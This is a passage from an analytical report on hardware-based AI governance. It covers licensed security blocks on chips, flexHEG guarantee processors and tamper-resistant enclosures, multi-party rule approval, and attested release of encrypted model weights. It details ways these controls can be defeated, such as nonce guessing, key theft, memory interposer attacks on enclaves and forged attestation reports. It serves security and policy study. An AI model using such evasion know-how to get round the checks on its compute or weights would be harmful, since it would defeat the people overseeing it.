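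At that point an attacker would know, on average, 25 of the 50 bits required for a new nonce. Guessing the other 25 could take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about 34 million. With a one-second delay per attempt, Petrie calculates that the attack would take about a year.

This holds only if the attacker has to keep working on a typical nonce. Some nonces request mostly bits the attacker already knows, and an attacker who can keep getting new nonces will eventually receive one of these. When half the secret is known, each requested bit has a 75% chance of being right, because the attacker knows half of the bits and will guess half of the rest correctly on average. An attempt therefore gets all 50 bits right with probability 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one attempt a second, each with a new nonce, the expected time falls from about a year to 20 days. If generating the nonce and checking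 the license each take a second, it is about 41 days.

The 5,000-bit figure is a worst case. Random overlap between licenses would usually leave only about 39% of the secret exposed, which would lengthen the 20-day attack to about two years. If the secret were doubled to 20,000 bits, 100 licenses would expose at most a quarter of it, and the same attack would take around 500 years. The block also has to enforce the delay after every restart and keep the attacker from shortening it. Without a limit on fresh nonces and guesses, an attacker could make even a few million attempts quickly.

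### Theft or loss of the signing keys

Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and keeping the verifier's private keys in hardware security modules, which sign messages without releasing the key. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that the theft of one key exposes only one batch.

Wiring the public key into the chip during fabrication protects it, but also prevents the manufacturer from replacing it with a firmware update. If the matching private key is stolen, every chip with that public key will keep accepting forged licenses. Using a separate key for each batch limits how many chips are affected, but the factory has to change part of the pattern it prints on the silicon for each new key.

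To guard against destruction of the keys, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places under strict physical access controls. Backups make permanent loss less likely but give thieves more places to steal the keys from. A threshold scheme is also vulnerable to loss. If six of nine holders must sign, a saboteur who destroys four shares disables the chips permanently.

Using several kinds of block makes theft harder because an attacker needs the keys or secrets for all of them. Losing the keys for just one kind would still stop the chip.

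### Random numbers leaving an isolated site

Operators of air-gapped data centers may object to sending thousands of random numbers to an outside party. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kB. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kB per round of licensing, roughly in line with Petrie's figure, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB.

Someone could hide stolen data among the nonces. Encrypted data also looks random, so an inspector can't tell the two apart by looking. A site with 10,000 chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two rounds of licensing a day would send out 3.2 GB of nonces a day. If all of it were stolen data, a one-terabyte model file could leave in about ten months. With 1,000 blocks per chip, it would take more than eight years.

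An attacker could not replace genuine nonces with stolen data for long, because the blocks would reject the resulting licenses and the chip would stop. The attacker would need blocks designed to leak data through their own nonces, or would have to add extra requests, which the site can catch by counting. With Petrie's counter-based variant, the site can also catch leaking blocks, because it can predict each nonce and check it before anything leaves. That check is a good reason to prefer counters at very sensitive sites, even though they depend on antifuses.

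### The manufacturer's position

The manufacturer or one of its suppliers could add a back door that defeats every block or turns the blocks against legitimate users. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If 10,000 chips in a run of a million had a back door, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspectors would still have to recognize the change among billions of transistors. Comparing the chips with the approved design also wouldn't reveal a back door that was already in the design.

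The blocks also need the support of leading chip designers, and NVIDIA is publicly opposed. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government initiative that combined encryption with government access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper system, and NVIDIA argues that it created central vulnerabilities and undermined users' confidence. Petrie's blocks would not give the verifier access to anyone's data if they worked as designed, so the privacy comparison is weak. The concern about central vulnerabilities is stronger, because thousands of independent blocks still accept licenses from a small set of signing keys.

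Ma and Forzani classify Petrie's design as a full-chip shutdown and object that it also stops harmless work. In their simulations of an NVIDIA A100, reducing one part of the cache, the chip's fast temporary memory, to an eighth of its size cut performance by 80% when a language model was processing its input, but had almost no effect when the model was generating text. Increasing the cache's delay slowed text generation about as much as the smaller cache had slowed input processing. A verifier might be more willing to use a control that slows a suspicious workload than one that shuts down a whole data center. For stolen chips, however, the design is meant to stop all work, and harmless work on them needs no protection.

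### From a paper design to working chips

In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, a category for plausible mechanisms without working prototypes. He also noted that spreading the blocks across the chip leaves them exposed, because no single protective boundary surrounds them. Work on the design has continued, and Ma and Forzani cite a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos, *Security Block Architecture*. Forzani's circuit provides some evidence that a small authenticated switch can work inside a GPU design, but it is one module with a shared secret key. It does not test whether thousands of public-key blocks can operate together or survive physical attack.

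Deployment would also be slow. Ansari notes that CNAS expected sufficiently wide deployment to take another four years, after 18 months to four years of development. Petrie cites research finding that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, chips without them would provide half of the total after 10 months and about 6% after 40. But someone with enough of the older chips could keep using them without a license.

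Petrie suggests that later versions could restrict a chip to particular model weights or approved workloads, and that the blocks could sign a record of the computations they allowed. Signing would require a private key on the chip, a kind of secret that his main design avoids.

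## Local compliance processors with rules set by several parties

A license check shows that somebody has approved the use of a chip, but it leaves the verifier to judge what the chip is computing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would handle part of this judgment with a small trusted computer beside the chip. This computer, called the guarantee processor, would monitor the chip's work and check it against rules, such as a limit on the computing used for any one model. A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The verifier would set the rules instead of approving each period of use, and several governments could share that role.

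The idea comes from David Dalrymple (davidad) of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, argues that governments can effectively impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that no credible effort could get around them. In Dalrymple's original version, chips would automatically enforce an internationally agreed ruleset, have no software bugs, and fully resist physical attack. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was, and the rules would limit what later rules could demand.

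ARIA commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, 2025), concluded that early devices probably could not achieve it, and widened the definition to include devices that only verify. The owner of such a device can prove to others, for example, that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing how the model works. An owner could also prove that no secret training run took place, by showing that signed records of permitted work account for a data center's whole capacity.

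An owner could make a binding commitment, a middle option between verification and outside enforcement. The owner would lock its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period and prove to others that it can't remove the lock early.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the study, describes the hardware. The guarantee processor would be an open-source, general-purpose processor with a reliable clock, small enough for outsiders to audit. To protect against a back door in any one processor, three from different manufacturers could run the same instructions, and the device would act on the result that at least two of them produced.

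The guarantee processor can be much slower than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main computing units. The processor could redo a random sample of operations and compare the results with those the chip reported. If it rechecks one operation in 192, a chip that misreports 1,000 operations escapes detection with probability (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the sample is unpredictable to the chip and that the processor receives the true inputs.

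If the enclosure is used for verification, tampering only has to leave evidence that an inspector can find. Enforcement requires a stronger enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can remove the rules, because a state that openly breaks the rules doesn't care about leaving evidence.

One way to detect an attack is to run a mesh of fine wires through the enclosure's walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts the mesh. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The device could respond by erasing the secret keys, sending a destructive voltage through the chip, blowing thousands of antifuses or igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface. Petrie and colleagues want the self-destruct mechanism to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

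Heat and repairs make such an enclosure hard to build for AI chips. A single Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts, and that heat has to cross the boundary without giving an attacker a way in. A closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass the heat to liquid outside through a heat exchanger at the boundary. Hardware also fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain a part that needs replacing. Spare chips inside could keep the rack running without anyone opening the enclosure.

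### Putting the processor on the data path

An attacker might be able to feed false readings to a guarantee processor that only monitors the AI chip from outside its data path. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. The guarantee processor reads this traffic and can block it. It also controls which chips can work together.

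1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips that its own chip will send to. It can use a local table or ask an outside authority, which may refuse the connection.
3. The processor creates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each permitted recipient and sends it to them.
4. The interlock encrypts everything its chip sends with that key. Any chip outside the declared group receives only unreadable data.

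The interlock treats the AI chip as a black box, so its designers need little information from the chip's manufacturer. But the closer it sits to the chip, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over the link to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes 75 operations, which would require about 11% of the chip's computing power for the memory traffic, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the network link, although dedicated circuits would probably do the work.

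They consider the most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock to be the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Data center operators can already replace these cards with ones from another company, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers.

However, some traffic bypasses the network card. In NVIDIA's NVL72 system, for example, data moves among 72 chips over NVLink. An interlock on the card could monitor how racks work together, but it would have to read the chips' memory to monitor activity inside a rack. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify those readings.

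### How long it would take and what it would cost

Petrie and Aarne compare three ways of adding these functions to AI hardware.

| Option | What changes | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Manufacturers build the guarantee processor into new chips or circuit boards | Does nothing for existing chips | 3.7–7.9 years until it displaces older chips at the frontier |
| Retrofitted | Operators add a device or replace a part such as the network card | Easier for an attacker to separate from the chip | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
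| Firmware only | Manufacturers reprogram processors already in the machine | Relies on the existing, limited physical protection | 2–4 years if integration is easy |

For integrated hardware, changing the leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years, and the previous generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. If a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, when the study came out, the new chips would have displaced the old ones around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. Retrofits and firmware therefore had a better chance of arriving in time, though with weaker security.

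Software alone would be faster still. It could run in trusted execution environments and produce signed records of what a chip had done. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on this in 2025. But nothing would stop an owner from running different software that kept no records.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside project to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a network-card interlock and automated rule checks would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding integration and installation in a data center. They guess that data center operators might accept a cost increase for the finished system of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support.

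### Counting operations across many chips

The study's most detailed example is a limit on floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Regulators use the total as a rough indicator of a model's capability. A developer could try to evade a limit by splitting one training run into several that appear unrelated, so the count has to follow the data rather than be kept separately for each chip.

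In Petrie and Aarne's design, each interlock keeps a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with a count for each chip. It attaches this log to any data it sends. When an interlock receives data, it adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher of the two counts for chips already listed.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Separate entries prevent this double counting. The table continues the example with a third chip, C, which has done 400 operations of its own.

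| Event | Log afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | 3,500 |
| C receives results from both A and B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000; C: 400 | 3,900 |

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be about 28 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips typically exchange.

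A developer could still smuggle in the results of earlier work by labeling them as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all incoming data. An auditor would then have to confirm that the data came from people and not from another training run. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data whose hash somebody had recorded at least three months earlier. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30.)

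Mixture-of-experts models would be harder to limit in this way. They consist of several neural networks that each handle some of the inputs, and a developer could train the networks separately and keep each one under the limit. Petrie and colleagues respond that making the experts smaller would hurt performance, and that regulators could lower the limit to compensate.

### How the parties change the rules

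The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware. The processor installs an update to them only if it carries enough valid signatures from a list of authorized parties. An update can also change that list or the number of signatures that later updates need. The parties might require fewer signatures to adjust a number within an agreed range than to replace the whole system.

An owner who disliked the new rules could choose not to install them, so each ruleset would have an expiry date. After that date, the chip would lock unless it had received a newer version or an extension. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, suggests a lifetime of about a month for the first versions, which are more likely to have bugs, and longer lifetimes for later ones. With a three-month lifetime, an owner could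 keep using the old rules for up to three months after the parties had agreed to tighten them.

Aarne and Petrie prefer a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign any new rules. Smaller states could act together as a single approver. Requiring unanimity makes it hard for anyone to use the rules for narrow political ends, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

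The main alternative is a supermajority, perhaps with some states having more votes than others. Either system could let fewer approvers extend the existing rules when negotiations fail.

### Who can block whom

If six approvers have one vote each, a two-thirds rule and a simple majority both require four signatures. The table shows what happens when one, two or three approvers refuse to sign.

| Decision | A refuses | A and B refuse | A, B and C refuse |
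|---|---|---|---|
| New rules, unanimity | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| New rules, two-thirds | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Extension of old rules by a majority | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Extension of old rules by any one approver | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a rule that needs k votes out of n, one more than Aarne and Petrie write. Here n − k is two, and if A and B refuse, the other four can still pass the rule.

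Under a two-thirds rule, a state needs more than a third of the votes to have a veto, so at most two states can have one. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to want a veto. If a state had no veto, a coalition of others could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state. If three major powers all insisted on a veto, decisions would need close to unanimous support. However, states that worry about one country becoming too powerful might prefer a system in which the others can overrule it.

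### When the parties cannot agree

If new rules require unanimity and nobody can extend the old ones, a single refusal will eventually lock every chip. This could be especially dangerous if a state had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

Letting any one approver extend the old rules removes this threat, but an approver could then publicly sign stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If extensions required a majority, that approver would need accomplices, but a large enough group could again threaten a shutdown. With only three approvers, two could make demands of the third.

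Chips could also prove which version of the rules they are running, although a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost and move them to a secret site. Each approver's signing key could also be kept inside a device that can't sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

A baseline ruleset would make deadlock less harmful. When the full rules expired, the chip would fall back on a small set of permitted uses instead of locking. These might include work in small clusters or running particular models that authorities had permanently approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, since no later update could take these uses away. For the same reason, nobody could force owners to fix a mistake in the baseline, and Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very difficult to implement in early devices. Some people might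 also welcome the threat of a shutdown, because they think frontier AI development should continue only with every major party's consent.

### Could the enclosure withstand a state?

Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably break into the best current enclosures, and don't know what this would cost per device. In April 2025 only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. No one had publicly reported breaking them, but researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. AI chips would also need enclosures that handle far more heat.

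They reply that a flexHEG only has to make cheating not worthwhile, and that inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help to catch violators. This is a good answer for states that cheat secretly, because tampering with thousands of chips would be hard to hide. It is less convincing for a state that breaks the rules openly, since it could put thousands of experts to work, and a single software flaw might unlock all its chips at once.

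Aarne and Petrie use a simple game between two powers to ask when breaking an agreement would pay. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth W. If the agreement collapses, there is a probability d of a catastrophe. Otherwise, the side that broke it first wins with probability p. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement is then a bad bet if

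W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 74%. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original limit falls from 74% to about 68%.

Based on this model, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements that rely on verification to be more stable than ones that rely on automatic enforcement, provided that verification is enough to address the risks. When chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around them gains a large advantage, because its rivals' chips are still locked. When chips only verify compliance, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation, which keeps p closer to 50%. But an agreement based on verification would also leave both sides with large amounts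 of unrestricted computing power, so its collapse could start a very fast race.

### Complexity and capture

Checking a workload is much harder than checking a license. For complex rules, Petrie and Aarne would have the processor log every operation and movement of data. They estimate that 100,000 chips working together would produce about a gigabyte of such logs every second, so many processors would have to share the checking. Some distinctions also don't appear in the computation. For example, a program that finds security flaws may look the same whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them.

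Petrie and colleagues would start with simple properties, such as the number of operations or linked chips, and use inspections and intelligence for the rest. This is more realistic than the original vision but gives up much of the privacy that made it attractive, because inspectors need to know who owns the chips and where they are.

The approvers could also misuse their power. Petrie and colleagues answer that several states would have to agree on any new rule, and that verification alone would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. They add that governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway if they came to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Requiring several signatures protects against abusive new rules as long as the approvers have different interests. If the approvers agree among themselves, it does little to protect people or countries without a vote.

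### Prototypes and funding

In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that work was under way on an open-source proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements.

By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had described a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. These measurements are hard to fake without physical changes and may help identify what kind of work the chip is doing. They don't give the guarantee processor the control over data that an interlock would. The outside project that could cost up to $100 million was still a recommendation then.

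ARIA paid for the three-part study. An undated announcement of other funding for related work, *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, invites work on verifying where chips are, which a device can do without assessing what the chip computes.

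## Releasing the key to model weights after a remote check

Unlike chips, model weights are easy to copy, so a developer who sends a model to someone else's computer has to keep the computer's owner from reading the weights. In attested key release, the developer encrypts the weights and sends the decryption key only to a machine that passes a remote check. The machine decrypts the weights and runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. Companies can already buy the parts for this scheme, unlike those for flexHEGs.

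Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the scheme for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The scheme involves the model's owner, a service provider that supplies the computers, and a user who sends the input, and none of them has to trust the others with their secrets. The machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, because computing directly on encrypted data is still too slow for large models.

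### From an encrypted file to a running model

The verifier is a key management service, which stores keys and uses or releases them only under set rules. The controller is the enclave and the hardware that protects it. The sequence below follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design but adds a nonce.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to the key service. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
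2. As the provider's machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the boot code up to the program that will load the model. The hardware records these hashes, which are called measurements.
3. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. The key service sends it a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a report that covers the measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key.
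5. The key service checks that the signature comes from recognized hardware with acceptable firmware, that the measurements match software the owner has approved, and that the nonce is the one it just sent.
6. The service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that enclave has the private key that can open it.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

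The secure boot in Petrie's firmware licenses stops altered software from running. Step 2 only measures the software, so the operator can still run anything on the machine, but the key service will not release the key if the measurements are wrong.

The enclave can reach the key service only through programs the provider controls. The provider can block messages between the two, just as a chip's owner can discard a license, but it can't read the weight key inside them.

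Pattern Labs and Anthropic's outline includes the temporary key but no nonce. The temporary key alone makes old reports less useful. If an attacker records a report on Monday and replays it on Friday, the service will encrypt the weight key to Monday's temporary key, but the matching private key should have disappeared when that enclave shut down. A nonce would also protect against an attacker who copied the private key before the shutdown, because the service would reject Monday's report.

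### What a passing report proves

A passing report shows that recognized hardware started software the owner had approved, but not that the software is free of flaws. The enclave may contain an operating system and large machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, and a bug in how the enclave reads user input could let an attacker run code inside it, where the weights are decrypted. The measurements would still match, since the machine took them before the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component the enclave does not need.

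A matching hash is also of little use unless the parties know what the program does. A provider that compiles the program could add code that leaks the weights, and an owner that compiles it could add code that leaks users' data. The parties can instead share the source code, each compile it with a process that always gives the same output, and compare the results. Sharing the code exposes no secrets because the program is only a loader, and the model arrives separately.

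If someone later finds a flaw in an approved program, the owner has to remove that program from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, pass the check, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Petrie's firmware licenses have the same problem with old releases, but it is easier to fix here because the owner changes one policy at the key service, while a chip regulator has to get new firmware onto every chip.

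The check also doesn't cover how people use the model. Someone who asks the model for help with a cyberattack is still using approved code on genuine hardware. If users encrypt their requests all the way to the enclave, neither the provider nor the model's owner can read them. An owner who wants to limit use therefore has to build the limits into the approved program before releasing the key.

### Who controls the key service

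It is most convenient to use a key service run by the cloud company that also runs the model, since some of these companies have key services that can check enclave reports. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can change the release policy and decrypt the weights without touching an enclave. The cloud company could also bypass the policy. Both attacks defeat the verifier, so the machine's protections don't keep the weights safe.

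The owner can run the service on its own machine, which removes the cloud company's access. The owner then has to build a secure key store and write code that checks reports correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both are difficult. A mistake in checking the signature would let a malicious program pass as the approved one. The owner could also divide the service among several holders so that no single administrator can release a key.

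A third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as effectively requiring this for its two highest security levels, which cover theft by state-backed groups and the most capable nations. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service would lose its keys if it shut down.

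For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This causes little disruption while the machines keep running, because they don't need the service to answer requests. A machine that restarts while the service is offline can't get the key, so it can't load the weights.

### What companies offer now

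Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space and Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs all provide enclaves with attestation. Amazon designed Nitro so that its own staff have no access to customers' data. An outside firm has reviewed this claim, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but customers can't easily check it themselves.

Most large models run on GPUs, which are physically separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover both. Besides producing attestation reports, NVIDIA's H100 can receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and switch off its debugging features. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the confidential version of the H100 shipped in 2023, and Google announced confidential computing clusters with H100s in May 2025. If a GPU lacks these features, the main processor's enclave can claim exclusive use of it, but the data then travels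 to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that some attacks may succeed.

An H100 can do ordinary work without anyone's approval. In confidential mode, it can't run jobs until software in the protected virtual machine marks it as ready, normally after a successful attestation. But whoever controls that virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready without the check, so protecting the model weights depends on the key service withholding their key from any GPU that fails attestation. Such a GPU can still run other models.

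### A test with two secrets

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, by Xiaodong Li, Mingyuan Ma and Dongbo Yan, reports a working system in which an adapter's owner and a client each check the same service. TDX is an Intel technology that makes a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The system combines a small public language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a private adapter trained to extract hotel and restaurant details from conversations. The owner releases the adapter's key, and the client releases its conversation, only if four conditions hold:

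- the hardware's signature is valid;
- the platform's security status is acceptable;
- the measured software is on the approved list;
- the report belongs to the current connection.

To check the last condition, each party recalculates the digest in the signed report from what it can see of the connection. In 18 tests on existing reports, Li, Ma and Yan altered the nonce, the role or another input to the digest, and their checker rejected every altered version.

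They also started the service three times normally and twice after tampering. One tampered version contained a modified program that still gave its old name, and the other had different startup settings. Both failed the check before either party had sent a secret.

Another experiment tested whether the service would use the files it had checked. One loader verified the model file and then reopened it to run it. When the researchers replaced the file between those two steps, all 180 outputs changed. A second loader ran the same bytes it had verified, and all 180 outputs stayed the same. A read-only disk image also solves the problem, because nobody can replace the file. A scheme that checks software only at startup needs one of these protections for anything the software reads later.

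The service took 0.94% longer to answer than the same model alone (95% interval 0.64% to 1.26%). Short requests had the largest overhead, at 2.22%. Both versions gave identical answers in all 400 test conversations. However, both ran inside the same TDX virtual machine, so the comparison leaves out the overhead of TDX itself. The model ran on eight virtual processors without a GPU, so the result is weak evidence about the overhead of protecting a frontier model.

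The cloud machine reported its security status as "OutOfDate". A strict policy rejected that status, so Li, Ma and Yan had to use one that accepted it. An owner of valuable weights would face the same choice whenever a provider was slow to install updates. The study also excludes attacks that infer secrets from the use of shared hardware. This exclusion is substantial because a TDX host still shares physical hardware with the virtual machines it can't read (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026).

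Other research from 2026 casts doubt on the fourth condition. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None of them prevented an attack in which a client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. Li, Ma and Yan argue that a different endpoint would have a different public key and fail their check. Their offline tests support this for altered reports, but they did not test a live relay attack.

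### Physical attacks on the enclave

Enclaves encrypt what they store in a server's main memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in current server versions, the same data at the same memory address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An attacker can exploit this with an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its slot.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two such attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used interposers costing $50 to $1,000 on servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap mainly broke secrecy. Its researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said they extracted the attestation keys of SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, so that an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. Battering RAM mainly attacked integrity, by redirecting protected memory addresses. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop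 it, put the cost of the hardware at under 50 euros.

Later in 2025, TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to the newer DDR5 memory. It extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a different attack on DDR5 servers. The attack uses a device that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The encryption doesn't detect this, because old data still decrypts correctly.

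| Attack | Guarantee lost | Access and equipment cost | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Integrity and secrecy of memory in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Limited physical access; under €50 | Intel calls it out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of SGX attestation keys, with DDR4 | Physical access; up to about $1,000 | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of keys in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel calls it out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
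| DDRop (2026) | Freshness of memory on Intel and AMD servers; authenticity of TDX reports | Brief physical access and software control of the server; under $200 | Both call it outside their threat models |

The attacks are also quick enough that they could be carried out during a maintenance visit. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, gives about 15.

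For key release, a stolen attestation key is worse than a break-in at one enclave. An attacker who extracts the key from a machine they own can sign a report describing an approved enclave that does not exist. A key service that relies on the report alone would then send the weight key to an unprotected computer. According to the forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report that verified with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", despite containing nonsensical measurements. The strict policy that Li, Ma and Yan had to relax would not have caught this forgery. According to The Hacker News, the stolen keys also compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection, because they let an attacker run AI workloads without an enclave.

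### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products aren't designed to stop this kind of attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded to DDRop the same way.

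Their position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers and trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings. It is much less reassuring for a developer who sends weights to a customer's own premises, because the customer has all the physical access these attacks require. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this kind of deployment among the benefits of confidential inference. They also note that RAND's two highest security levels require enclaves that protect against physical attacks, a requirement the affected server products do not meet.

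A hardware fix would probably reduce performance. Intel's enclaves for personal computers resisted this class of attack by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued them, partly because they were slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware is not realistic as of 2026. It proposes that organizations endorse the machines they are responsible for, so that a verifier can consider who endorsed a machine as well as what its processor reports.

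Stolen attestation keys would be less useful if the key service released keys only to listed machines in guarded data centers, because an attacker could not simply buy a server and extract its attestation key. But the owner of the weights would again have to trust the company that guards the building, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer that can't accept this could keep its most valuable models in isolated enclaves at its own laboratory.

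### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks published in 2026 require no physical access to the hardware, so guards would not prevent them. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that an administrator of a host server could change what a protected virtual machine was doing and run code inside it. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released processor updates. Another attack, Fabricked, let a malicious host read protected memory and forge AMD's attestation reports. Tom's Hardware describes it as succeeding every time. AMD issued firmware updates for that attack too.

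An update protects the weights only if the key service refuses machines that haven't installed it. Even that may not be enough if an attacker has extracted the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that did this on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. An attacker with this secret can sign reports that list newer firmware than the chip is running, so the key service would have to stop accepting that chip altogether.

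### After the key has been released

A key service can refuse the next request, but it can't take back weights that have already left the enclave, and the owner may not know they are gone.

This makes the number of machines matter in a different way than it does for chip licenses. Petrie's scheme can tolerate the loss of a few chips, because an attacker needs thousands of them to train or run large models at scale. With weights, one leak is enough. If each machine independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, a model on 1,000 machines has a

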